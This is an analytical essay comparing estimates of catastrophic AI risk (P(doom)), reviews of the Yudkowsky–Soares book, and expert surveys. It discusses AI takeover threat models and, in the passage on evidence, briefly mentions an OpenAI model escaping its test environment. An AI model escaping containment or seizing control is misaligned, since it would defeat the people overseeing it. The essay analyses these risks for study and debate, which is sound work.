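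One careful developer may still not be enough. In the book's story (quoted under Harms's reply), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that Sable's makers notice the problem and stop, and that another company with even fewer safeguards then "would charge ahead". If five companies each build a superintelligence, each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and no company's success protects anyone from another's failure, the total risk is 41%. At 50% each, the total is 97%, so several moderately dangerous projects can add up to near-certain catastrophe. The calculation no longer holds if governments shut down the other projects after the first success, or if the first safe superintelligence can stop a later dangerous one.

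Risks can also accumulate within a single company. A commenter under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, apparently Kokotajlo, expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next and any generation could go wrong. With only one such try and the usual amount of optimism, the commenter would give people about a two-thirds chance of success. At those odds, the chance of at least one failure is 56% over two independent tries and exceeds 95% only after eight. After adding the effects of secrecy, poor understanding and racing, the commenter puts the chance of failure under the companies' current plans at 80% or 90%. This conditional estimate falls short of near-certainty, and the commenter's overall p(doom) is lower still, because humanity may agree on good international rules before it is too late.

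### The exchange between MacAskill and Bensinger

In September 2025 MacAskill posted a short, critical review of the book on X. He objected that Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period, when AI moves from roughly human level to well beyond it. He argued that people could align or control an AI slightly below human level, use it to help with the next one, and continue in that way, so they would not have to align a vastly superhuman system directly.

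In his reply, Bensinger took MacAskill to be asking governments to stand by while companies raced to build superintelligence, based on five disputed assumptions, including that progress would be gradual and that imperfect alignment would be good enough. Bensinger thought it hard to be more than 90% confident that all five were true, which would leave at least a 10% chance of ruin. He argued that people would try to stop their families from boarding a plane with those odds.

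MacAskill answered that he held no such view. He supports monitoring computing power and wants to slow the period in which AIs rapidly improve themselves. He added that a "10% chance of ruin" was neither the book's thesis nor what he had been arguing against. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, and gave 1–40% as a range for this general outlook and 1–10% as his own estimate. He thinks the right response is to pursue many technical and political measures that each help a little. He granted that someone could consistently believe both that the risk is 10% and that only a global moratorium would lower it, but said he knew of no one who did.

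MacAskill is right that Bensinger's case against the five assumptions gives only a minimum for the risk. Even if the case succeeds completely, that minimum is around 10%. This is a good argument against racing ahead, but it falls far short of establishing the unqualified claim. To get from 10% to 95%, Bensinger would have to show that at least one of the assumptions almost certainly fails, and that people almost certainly die whenever one fails.

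After a conversation with Shlegeris, Bensinger accepted that he had been too confident in his reading of MacAskill, though he still thought most readers of the review would read it as he had. He also said that people at MIRI care much more about agreement on slowing down and monitoring than about whether the risk is, say, 20–50% or far higher. Shlegeris replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to center their book on the stronger claim, so reviewers could reasonably respond to it.

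The choice between the two claims affects which actions are worth taking. If the risk is 30% and a set of safety measures can lower it to 20%, those measures are extremely valuable. If catastrophe is nearly certain whatever researchers learn in the next few years, the same measures achieve almost nothing, and people should put nearly all their effort into a halt. MacAskill also worries about how people receive the stronger message. He describes a conversation with someone who takes the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person equated "AI safety" with stopping AI, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to keep hearing an idea they considered dumb.

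### Whether near-certainty needs a sudden jump

In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine Asterisk, Collier argues that the book's certainty depends on a premise that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend. She thinks they need a *fast takeoff*, a rapid and sharp rise from below human ability to far above it, but they give it only two sentences in their introduction. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she thinks people will have more than one chance at alignment. Yudkowsky had replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but Collier disagreed.

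In his reply to Collier, Harms defends Yudkowsky by distinguishing how fast an AI improves from whether a failure can be undone. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, doesn't improve itself dramatically until it already controls the planet. Harms says they wrote the story that way to show that their case doesn't require rapid self-improvement. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have noticed late. Existing spacecraft and experience from earlier missions would be very useful for deflecting it, but we would still have only one attempt, because a failure would kill everyone. Bensinger makes a similar point with a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows slowly, but tests of the general's loyalty before a coup is possible may not predict how he will behave once it is.

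Collier conceded in the comments that her original wording was too extreme. She still thought the story required a radical difference between the first dangerous AI and those before it, because otherwise lessons from earlier failures would still apply. Her more important objection was that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current techniques *will* fail, when their evidence shows only that these techniques might. She would have agreed with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

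She also doubted that there is any fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. A takeover requires factories, experiments and cooperation as well as thought, and the biologists she had asked were very skeptical that an AI could design a new biological weapon without many slow experiments. Whether an AI succeeds also depends on its opponents, so the same AI might be able to defeat a careless world but not a prepared one, which would contradict the no-difference premise. Harms could answer that preparation only moves the critical point to a more capable AI. But that would give people more time and practice, which might lower the risk.

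Another commenter on Harms's reply goes further and denies that there will be a single critical moment. If parents kept having slightly smarter children through genetic engineering, the enhanced people would gradually come to run companies and governments, but nobody could say which day they took over. The commenter expects AI to gain power in a similar way, with people fixing faults as they appear. Someone else replies that the lack of a clear moment could make things worse, because humanity might pass the point of no return long before any visible takeover, without an event alarming enough to make people change course.

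Gradual progress therefore gives people more chances to learn but does not guarantee that they will learn enough. As Collier intended, her objection refutes the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain without denying that it is a danger.

In a later comment, a participant who is apparently Harms agrees that the book fails to show that we would certainly die if somebody built superintelligence. He also rejects the defense that the book only concerns today's alignment techniques, calling it a "motte", a modest claim to which people retreat when a bolder one is attacked. "What matters is whether our future alignment skill will be up to the task", he writes, and nobody can easily know how advanced alignment science will be when superintelligence arrives. Collier agreed, and gave Yudkowsky and Soares credit for attempting the harder argument about future techniques. If the book's claim concerns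 superintelligence that somebody builds soon, without unprecedented preparation, as another participant said, then its unqualified title is too broad.

### Predictable endpoints

Pessimists answer many of these doubts by saying that the end of a process can be easy to predict even when the steps are not. Nobody can say where each molecule in a hot cup of tea will be in an hour, but the tea will be cooler. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise distinguish easy calls about the future from hard ones. They don't know when superintelligence will arrive, who will build it or how it would defeat us, but they think it is an easy call that superintelligence would defeat us.

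The reviewer for The Argument illustrates this with young children who try to trap their parents in a room so that they can eat ice cream. The children don't know enough to see what is wrong with their plan, so they can't work out how the parents will escape. Anyone watching can still be confident that the parents will get out. The reviewer thinks plans to contain a superintelligence are a lot like this.

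The comparison is good evidence about a contest between us and a superintelligence that works against our interests, but not about whether a superintelligence would work against them. The reviewer points out that Yudkowsky and Soares also assume, mostly without argument, that nobody can soon build a system that is superintelligent at answering questions but has no long-term goals of its own. They argue at much greater length that training produces aims nobody chose. If they are right on both points, the endpoint argument supports the conditional claim. The reviewer was uncertain, both before and after reading the book, whether people could shape what an AI wants well enough to survive.

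The unqualified claim is harder to support because it requires predicting what people will know. In a comment apparently by Harms, the outcome of a conflict with a hostile superintelligence is described as an easy call, but the future state of alignment science as a hard one. Someone else in that discussion suggests a "medium call": AI's abilities are likely to advance faster than alignment, so drastic change is necessary. That seems a reasonable judgment of the current trend. A medium call might justify a probability of 70% or 80%, but not 95%, because people are wrong about medium calls fairly often.

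An overall estimate also requires forecasts of politics and technical progress, which are hard to make. We can predict that hot tea will cool because almost every path leads to that result. Perhaps almost every path leads to catastrophe once a hostile superintelligence exists. But the paths on which nobody builds a superintelligence, or people learn to build a safe one, avoid that catastrophe.

### The chance that the whole picture is wrong

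Apart from the uncertainty about events within the pessimists' picture, the picture itself might be mistaken. Perhaps training produces more predictable aims, or superintelligence is less powerful, than they think. *Model uncertainty* is the chance that a person's whole way of thinking about a problem is wrong, in which case the precise probabilities they derive from it may be useless.

Suppose a pessimist's picture implies a 99% risk of catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and that the risk would be 30% if the picture were wrong. To keep the conditional estimate at 95%, the pessimist can allow at most about a 6% chance that the picture is wrong, or about 10% if the risk would still be 60% in that case. Model uncertainty therefore applies to the conditional claim as well as the unqualified one. Someone who has studied the question for decades may be entitled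 to such confidence, but others with long experience of it, including Christiano, disagree about important parts of the picture.

The probability of human extinction can sometimes be estimated even though it has never happened before. Astronomers who saw an object the size of the Moon heading for Earth could be almost certain that we would die, although they had never observed such a collision, because everyone accepts the laws of motion and has tested them in other cases. We have no comparable theory of what a trained AI will want once it is far more intelligent than its makers, and this is what pessimists and moderates disagree about.

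More evidence won't necessarily bring the two sides together either. By Bayes' rule, an observation should raise someone's confidence in one theory relative to another only if that theory made the observation more likely. Another year without a catastrophe is little evidence for either side, because pessimists don't expect one until AI is much more capable. Other events may move the two sides' estimates in opposite directions. A pessimist might take the OpenAI model's escape from its test environment as a sign that safety methods are failing, while a moderate might take it as a chance to study the failure while it is still survivable. To settle the disagreement, the two sides would have to agree in advance on what each theory predicts.

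Moderates have a stronger argument when they appeal to surprises before superintelligence arrives. One commenter under Shlegeris's review thinks AIs below that level will probably, within a few years, change the world more than any earlier technology has. They might automate alignment research or help governments coordinate. Large numbers of people might recognize the danger, or fall in love with AIs and campaign for their rights. Some of these developments would help and others would do harm, but the commenter argues that such an unpredictable period should make us less confident that everyone will die.

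This argument affects the unqualified claim more than the conditional one. The conditional claim does not cover a superintelligence whose makers have learned from weaker AIs how to choose its aims, so someone can expect enormous surprises and remain just as sure of it. Political surprises mostly affect the unqualified claim, because they can change whether anyone builds superintelligence.

Surprises can also raise the risk. Another commenter in the same discussion, apparently Habryka, suspects that the period before superintelligence will make things worse on balance, because AI will create so much economic momentum that people will find it hard to stop when the systems become really dangerous. There is already some evidence for this. One commenter under Harms's reply estimated that AI accounted for more than 10% of the value of the S&P 500 in September 2025, and people in that discussion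 were citing the likely losses as a cost of a ban. A third person warns that surprises could bring outcomes much worse than extinction, which a probability of extinction would not capture.

However, a probability that is already near certainty can't rise much in response to surprises. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, because otherwise they should change it now. Someone at 98% can therefore give at most a 4% chance to news that would bring them down to 50%, and even then they would have to end up completely certain of catastrophe in the other 96% of cases. At 95%, the limit is 10%. A pessimist who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough that would make survival as likely as not can't consistently hold either figure for the unqualified claim.

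The same rule applies to moderates. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% can expect, with up to a 25% chance, news that would raise it to 80%, so they have much more reason than a pessimist to fear bad surprises. As Kraus writes, "Uncertainty cuts both ways". Not knowing what will happen before superintelligence is as good a reason to doubt a figure of 1% as a figure of 98%.

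## What individual estimates actually measure

An online encyclopedia's article on P(doom) has a table of well-known people's estimates. In December 2026 it listed 39 people, from the investor Marc Andreessen at 0% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose range goes up to 99.999999%. The figures share one column but don't all measure the same thing. Some people were estimating the risk if somebody builds superintelligence, while others were forecasting how the future will go. At least one was only describing which opinions seem reasonable. Thirteen entries have explanatory notes, but few of those notes give a condition for the estimate.

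PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, ranks many of the same people in its *List of p(doom) values*. For comparison, the list includes the odds of dying from Russian roulette or a gunshot wound to the chest.

The table below gives eleven people's figures, based on their own statements or the notes in the two lists. "Not given" means the lists omit that detail.

| Person | Figure | Condition | Time limit | Meaning of doom |
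|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | 50% | Superintelligence exists (in one statement); none (in another) | None | Everyone dies |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46%, listed as 50% | Somebody builds powerful AI | Ten years after that | Humanity irreversibly damages its future |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | "High risk" | None | Three years | AI takeover |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | None; allows for a 50% chance of no human-level AI | Apparently about a decade | Catastrophe, including through misuse |
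| Holden Karnofsky, 2022 | 10–90% | Transformative AI arrives very soon | Not given | AI takeover |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | Over 50% on his own reasoning; 10–20% after weighing other opinions | Unclear | Not given | "Existential threat" |
| Joep Meindertsma, undated | 40% | None; allows for a pause | Not given | Not given |
| Shane Legg, 2011 | 5–50% | Roughly human-level AI exists | About a year after that | Human extinction |
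| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | None | Ten years | Human extinction |
| Max Tegmark, 2025 | Over 90% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, 2024 | 99.9–99.999999% | Not given | 100 years | Not given |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, undated | Over 95% | Not given | Not given | Not given |

### Missing conditions

Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has given an estimate of 50% both with and without a condition. According to the encyclopedia's note, which cites a post from mid-October 2026, the 50% applies if somebody creates superintelligence. Less than two weeks earlier, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) put the chance that we all die "because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems" at about 50%, without that condition. Both statements can be exact only if superintelligence is almost certain to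 be created. But Irving also writes in the essay that our actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and calls for a pause now. If Irving gave a lasting pause a 20% chance, a conditional estimate of 50% would become an overall estimate of 40%. Irving does not claim precision and uses the number to convey that basic debates about AI remain unresolved, so the difference in wording may not be deliberate.

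Bengio's 20% is an overall estimate. In 2023 he explained that its inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. The product of these two is more than 25%, so something else must have lowered the result. If nearly all of the 20% comes from futures in which human-level AI arrives within the decade, Bengio's risk in those futures is 20/50, or 40%. That would put him only about ten points below Irving on similar conditions, although Irving's figure in the encyclopedia's table is two and a half times Bengio's. The comparison is rough because Bengio's condition is human-level AI and his catastrophes include some that people cause on purpose.

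The correction may be larger for Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI. His estimate is 40%, and PauseAI notes that the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'". If a pause accounts for 45 of those 60 points, the probability of catastrophe without one is 40/55, or 73%. If it accounts for 55 points, the figure is 89%. At about 58 points, which is also consistent with the note, he would be nearly certain of catastrophe without a pause. His moderate overall estimate might therefore combine pessimism about AI with more faith in politics than most people have.

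Conditions matter even more for the highest estimates in the column. The encyclopedia lists Yudkowsky's figure as over 95%, with no date or condition. But his book's thesis is conditional, and so is the official position of his institute, MIRI. *The Problem* (2024) reports that MIRI's research scientists think that if developers create smarter-than-human AI this decade, "the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe". This replaces the book's condition about methods with a date. MIRI would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, but that forecast doesn't give the probability that governments will fail to stop it. Yudkowsky campaigns for a halt, and anyone who reads his 95% as an overall estimate has to assume that he gives halts, long delays and safer methods a combined chance of around 5%.

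People also attribute figures to Yudkowsky that he rejects. In a 2024 interview, Hinton said that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident. The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies denies this and calls 99.999% "an insane degree of confidence". Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, appears at over 90% with no explanation.

Yampolskiy's entry has a time limit of 100 years but no condition. If it is an overall estimate, and a world without superintelligence is safe from AI, he gives at most a one-in-1,000 chance that nobody builds superintelligence in the next century at the lower end of his range, and at most one in 100 million at the upper end. The chance of survival differs by a factor of 100,000 between the two ends, though they look almost the same in the table. It is hard to see what evidence about treaties, let alone about AI, could support the upper figure.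 A conditional estimate that high would still be extreme, but it would not require a political forecast.

### Ranges and definitions

Two people in the encyclopedia have the same entry, 10–90%, for different reasons. In 2022, Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, considered a scenario in which transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the world economy, arrives very soon. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who was highly confident about whether AI would take over in that scenario, such as someone who put the odds under 10% or over 90%. The range therefore describes which opinions he finds reasonable, not his own estimate. A 2023 list on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, gives 50% for Karnofsky, with a note that this answers "a somewhat related question". Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, got his range from an interviewer, who guessed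 that the interviewer's own P(doom) was between 10% and 90%. Leike replied that he would probably give the same range.

The encyclopedia lists an estimate of about 5–50% from Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and dates it to May 2025, but it comes from a 2011 interview. The interviewer asked about the consequences of "badly done AI", and Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the period within a year of something like human-level AI. The entry omits the condition that human-level AI exists, and its date places an estimate made before modern language models among those from 2025.

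Christiano's figures show how much the definition matters. The list on Alexander's blog gives Christiano 10–20% in March 2023, and the encyclopedia gives 50% as of that May. He need not have changed his mind in between. In late April he published several estimates at once:

- a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over;
- a 22% chance of an AI takeover when later systems, built by other AIs, also count;
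- a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete;
- a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in those ten years.

The first of these is consistent with the March list, and the last is the source of the encyclopedia's 50%. The encyclopedia's note also replaces "most humans die" with "human extinction", although Christiano meant the deaths of more than half of humanity.

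His recent statements are harder to compare with these. In September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board, Axios quoted him as expecting that we will permanently lose control of superintelligence if we build it "without more robust alignment". This is very close to the conditional claim, but it has no number and concerns loss of control. He added that most people *could* die if that happened. In November he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which is an overall forecast with a deadline. This forecast suggests that he has become more worried since 2023 or that he expects powerful AI sooner. The September statement alone would not show this, because someone can put the overall chance of a takeover at 22% and also expect to lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment.

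Different definitions can even reverse an apparent ranking. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his P(doom) at about 12% in 2025 and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction by 2050 makes up at least three quarters of his P(doom). Christiano gave a 46% chance of an irreversible mistake within ten years of powerful AI, but only a 20% chance that most people die in that period, so fewer than half of his catastrophes involve deaths on that scale within the ten years. The encyclopedia lists the two men at 12% and 50%, a much wider gap than the one between their estimates of mass death.

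Axios reports estimates from two people at Anthropic. Hubinger, who leads its Alignment Science team, puts the risk of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, puts the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Amodei's number is higher, but the outcome he describes is vaguer and has no deadline, so we can't tell which of them thinks extinction is more likely.

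### Independent impressions

Hinton's two figures also differ because only one is an *independent impression*, meaning what a person concludes from their own reasoning before adjusting for the opinions of others. In the 2024 interview, Hinton said that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He said that a figure taking into account the opinions of everyone he knew would be 10–20%.

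The book's website quotes only the first figure, while most news reports quote only the second. Reports also define the lower figure differently. TechSpot reported that in 2025 Hinton gave a 10–20% chance that AIs "will take over" and called this "just a wild guess". The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* presents the same percentages as his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within three decades. A takeover that leaves people alive, or one that happens in 40 years, would count in the first version but not in the second.

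Hinton's 50% is his independent impression, and his 10–20% adjusts that for other people's opinions. This adjustment doesn't change which futures the estimate covers, as a condition would, so it would be a mistake to treat the 50% as a conditional estimate and the 10–20% as the overall one. A person can have an independent impression of either kind of probability, and it is unclear from Hinton's statement whether his 50% includes futures in which nobody builds superintelligence. Dividing one figure by the other is therefore not a way to estimate how likely he thinks it is that someone will build it.

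Adjusting for other people's views can change an estimate a lot. Suppose Hinton's independent impression is 60% and he thinks the other people he trusts average 5%. If he gives his own view a weight of about 18% in a simple weighted average, he ends up at 15%. That may be a sensible way to choose a figure to act on, but it makes the figure less informative to other people. If one researcher has an impression of 60%, four others have impressions of 5%, and all five adopt the group average, a list of their estimates will show five people who agree on 16%. A reader can't tell from the list that one of them had found an argument the others didn't accept. Averaging the five published figures gives 16% again, so it adds nothing to what any one of them shows.

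Deference changes extreme estimates much more than middling ones. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of someone at 1% who comes to think there is a 2% chance that 30% is the right figure, an 8% chance that zero is right and a 90% chance that 1% is right. The new estimate is 1.5%, which is 50% higher than the old one, even though zero seemed four times as likely to be right as 30%. Deference also pulls down estimates close to 100%. A pessimist at 98% who gives a 10% weight to a moderate at 20% must come down to about 90%. A published estimate of 98% must therefore be either an independent impression or the estimate of someone who gives the moderates' judgment very little weight, and readers can't tell which from a list that gives only the number.

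### How much of the spread is false

Suppose ten people all think there is a 60% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, a 50% chance of catastrophe if somebody does, and no danger otherwise. Five of them take P(doom) to mean the conditional risk and report 50%. The other five report the overall risk, which is 60% × 50%, or 30%. Their answers seem to show disagreement even though their beliefs are identical, and the average, 40%, is neither the conditional nor the overall risk.

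Other differences in wording would widen the range. If half of the chance that the AI is built falls within the next ten years, and catastrophe would follow quickly, the overall risk of catastrophe in that decade is 15%. If half of those catastrophes would kill everyone, the risk of extinction in that decade is 7.5%. The same beliefs can produce honest answers from 7.5% to 50%.

Alexander avoids this by stating what each number assumes. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines a point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He puts the chance that the first AIs past that point would want to do so at 20% given companies' current work on safety, and at 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged. If those AIs do not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits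 its potential, such as a bad regime or a war on the way to superintelligence. At the current level of safety effort, the total is 20% + 80% × 30%, or 44%. A journalist could therefore report Alexander's P(doom) as 20% or 44% without misquoting him, though both figures assume that AI passes the point of no return.

Unstated conditions cannot explain all the variation in the column, however. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the risk below 0.01%. Even if that is an overall estimate and LeCun gives superintelligence only a 1% chance of arriving, his conditional risk is still below 1%, far below Yudkowsky's. Unstated conditions distort comparisons most in the middle of the range. An overall estimate of 20% implies a conditional risk of 50% if superintelligence has a 40% chance of being built, and about 22% if it has a 90% chance. Many of the people with estimates between 10%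 and 50% may therefore hold similar views of the danger, or disagree sharply about it.

### Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog gave a very low estimate in a review that disputed the near-certainty expressed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He lists five things that could save us and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have failed. The descriptions below follow a paraphrase that he accepted as accurate, from Harms's reply, *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

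| What could save us | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AIs that could seize power | 10% | 0.9 |
| Ordinary training makes nearly all of them safe | 70% | 0.3 |
| Researchers invent other methods that make them safe | 70% | 0.3 |
| People catch dangerous AIs in time and ban them until they solve alignment | 60% | 0.4 |
| Even advanced AIs cannot defeat humanity | 20% | 0.8 |

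The chance that all five fail is

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

The book's thesis, however, concerns what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. The first row covers futures in which nobody does. In the fourth, people stop after a frightening near miss and resume only once they know how to proceed safely, which is a halt followed by a change of method. Both rows are good reasons to lower an overall estimate, but the thesis could be true in every detail and both would still apply. Without them, the result is

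0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 7.2%.

The 7.2% figure is the risk if developers go ahead whatever they see, which makes it the risk under an intervention, in the sense explained earlier. Ordinary conditioning gives a lower number. On the blogger's figures, nobody builds dangerous AIs in 1,000 of every 10,000 futures, and people shut them down after a warning in another 486. Catastrophe follows in 259 of the remaining 8,514, or 3%. This risk is lower because the shutdowns remove only futures with misaligned AIs, which leaves a larger share of safe ones. The pessimists' claim is about what building would cause, so 7.2% is the better figure to compare with theirs.

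Even 7.2% may be too low for the thesis as Yudkowsky and Soares state it. The second row covers alignment methods like those companies use today. The third covers methods that researchers have yet to invent, which would also count as a change of method if they brought a substantially better understanding of AI. Removing that row as well leaves 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. But the blogger's reasons for hope in the third row include some techniques that already exist, such as reading an AI's chain of thought and testing it in staged situations, so his estimate of the risk from present methods probably lies between 7% and 24%. The 2.6% covers only AIs that turn on us themselves, and he gives a separate probability of about 8% to people using AI to cause a catastrophe.

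The blogger also argues that near-certainty is hard to reach in an argument with so many steps. He points out that even if each of the five safeguards had a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail would be only 59%. Removing the first and fourth rows raises this to 73%, still well below 95%. To reach 95%, each of the three remaining safeguards would need about a 98% chance of failing. The correction therefore weakens his objection to near-certainty but does not refute it.

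The mix-up explains only part of his disagreement with the book. The gap between 2.6% and 95% is about 92 points. Correcting for halts closes fewer than five of them, and counting all new methods as a change of method closes about 21. The rest is a real dispute about alignment and power. The blogger thinks ordinary training will probably produce safe AIs, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certainly won't. Even if he agreed with them completely about training and new methods, his last row would limit his conditional estimate to 80%.

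### Harms's reply

Harms answers the charge of overconfidence with his distinction between the book's thesis and people's confidence in it. He calls the charge ad hominem, because Yudkowsky and Soares could be overconfident even if superintelligence built with modern methods would kill us. He adds that inconclusive evidence is a fault in the evidence, not in the idea. This is a fair answer to the charge, but it doesn't rebut people who put the conditional risk at 7%, or even 24%, because they think the thesis itself is probably false.

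Harms also applies the blogger's criticism to the blogger's own estimate. A 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI means more than 97% confidence that it won't happen, which is more extreme than the average expert's opinion and much more extreme than the opinions of several people the blogger respects. Harms thinks the blogger's own standards should put him closer to the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates about 10%.

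According to the reply, the book makes two claims besides the one in its title: that humanity might plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that we should take drastic action to stop until we have better ones. When Harms asked what period the 10% chance of never building superintelligence covers, the blogger answered that he meant any time until the very distant future, and that a permanent failure of the technology and a global ban both count. Harms did not dispute the number but objected to using it as reassurance, because the pessimists predict "conditional doom, but also conditional hope", and whether the hope comes true depends on what people decide to do. P(doom) is low partly because people might ban the technology, and that reason disappears if the low number persuades them not to bother.

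Harms's most damaging criticism is that the blogger counts some reasons for optimism in the wrong row. The third row supposes that ordinary training has already failed, yet the blogger's reasons for optimism there include steering AIs through more training. Evidence that has already raised the chance of success in the second row shouldn't raise it again in the third. If the third row's chance of success fell from 70% to 40%, the 7.2% would double to 14.4%. The blogger also expects that researchers could catch an AI scheming. Harms argues that catching the AI doesn't fix it, and that if the discovery saves us by making people stop, it belongs with the shutdowns in the fourth row. Some of the blogger's confidence in alignment may therefore be confidence in a halt, which would still affect the estimate after the first and fourth rows were taken out.

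## What expert surveys asked

Lists of individual estimates mix answers to different questions. Surveys avoid some of this mixing because everyone who gets a question reads the same wording. But the wording varies between surveys, and sometimes within one. Some researchers ask people to assume that very capable AI exists, others leave open whether anyone will build it, and a few specify what companies and governments do. No major survey has included a question about superintelligence built with present methods, so none provides a direct estimate of P(D | B).

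### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The nearest recent attempt is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, panelists estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. They did so for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

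| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 10% is evidence about the conditional claim and is far below 95%, but it isn't quite the same probability. An AI that only matches the best humans is not a superintelligence, and a permanent loss of control that killed few people would not count as a catastrophe. The 10% also reflects the possibility that people stop in time, since some panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died.

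The 2% estimate allows for superintelligence, because even if progress is slow until 2030, someone could build it in the following 70 years.

To get an overall estimate from these figures, we would need the probability of each scenario. When the institute launched the panel in 2025, it had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would later say that each scenario for 2030 best matched reality. Its report at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, with 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. But someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the error, and the institute corrected its report, according to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

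If we treat the percentages as probabilities anyway, the remaining 49% goes to progress between slow and rapid. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is between 4% and 8%. This is only a rough guess, because it combines average answers from 2025 with median answers from 2026.

Other recent surveys asked for probabilities conditional on what people do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers, so the final figures are not independent. If organizations and governments continued their existing practices but added no new measures against AI risks (the "business-as-usual" scenario), the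 experts gave an average probability of 21.5% that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. With practical safety measures, the figure was lower but still above 10%.

Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or caused intangible damage on the scale of a civilization. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify. The 21.5% is therefore very weak evidence about the conditional claim or the overall chance of extinction or lost control.

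In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and Nate Soares describe a poll of people who came to hear Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. They asked about a much worse outcome, the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

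The assumption excludes a halt imposed by governments, but it doesn't guarantee that companies succeed in building superintelligence. The result is therefore between an overall estimate and a conditional one. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% for the same outcome without the assumption. The added wording doesn't explain the gap. Even if intervention removed all the danger, someone who gave 5% overall would have to think intervention 90% likely to give 50% without it, and hardly anyone thinks governments are that likely to intervene.

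A better explanation is the audience, who had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title and mostly did not work in academia. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this and several other differences, including the two years between the polls and the use of ranges instead of exact numbers. To measure the effect of the assumption, they could have left it out for a randomly chosen half of the audience.

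None of the ten self-described experts at the event raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Among people with a little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion about experts, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with polls taken just after a persuasive talk.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed national security practitioners for *Safety Takes a Back Seat* but didn't ask them for probabilities. Of those surveyed, 61% thought the chance of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set when deciding whether to keep pushing for American leadership in AI. One person's threshold could be 1% and another's 40%, so we can't work out either the conditional or the overall probability from this result.

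### Four questions from AI Impacts

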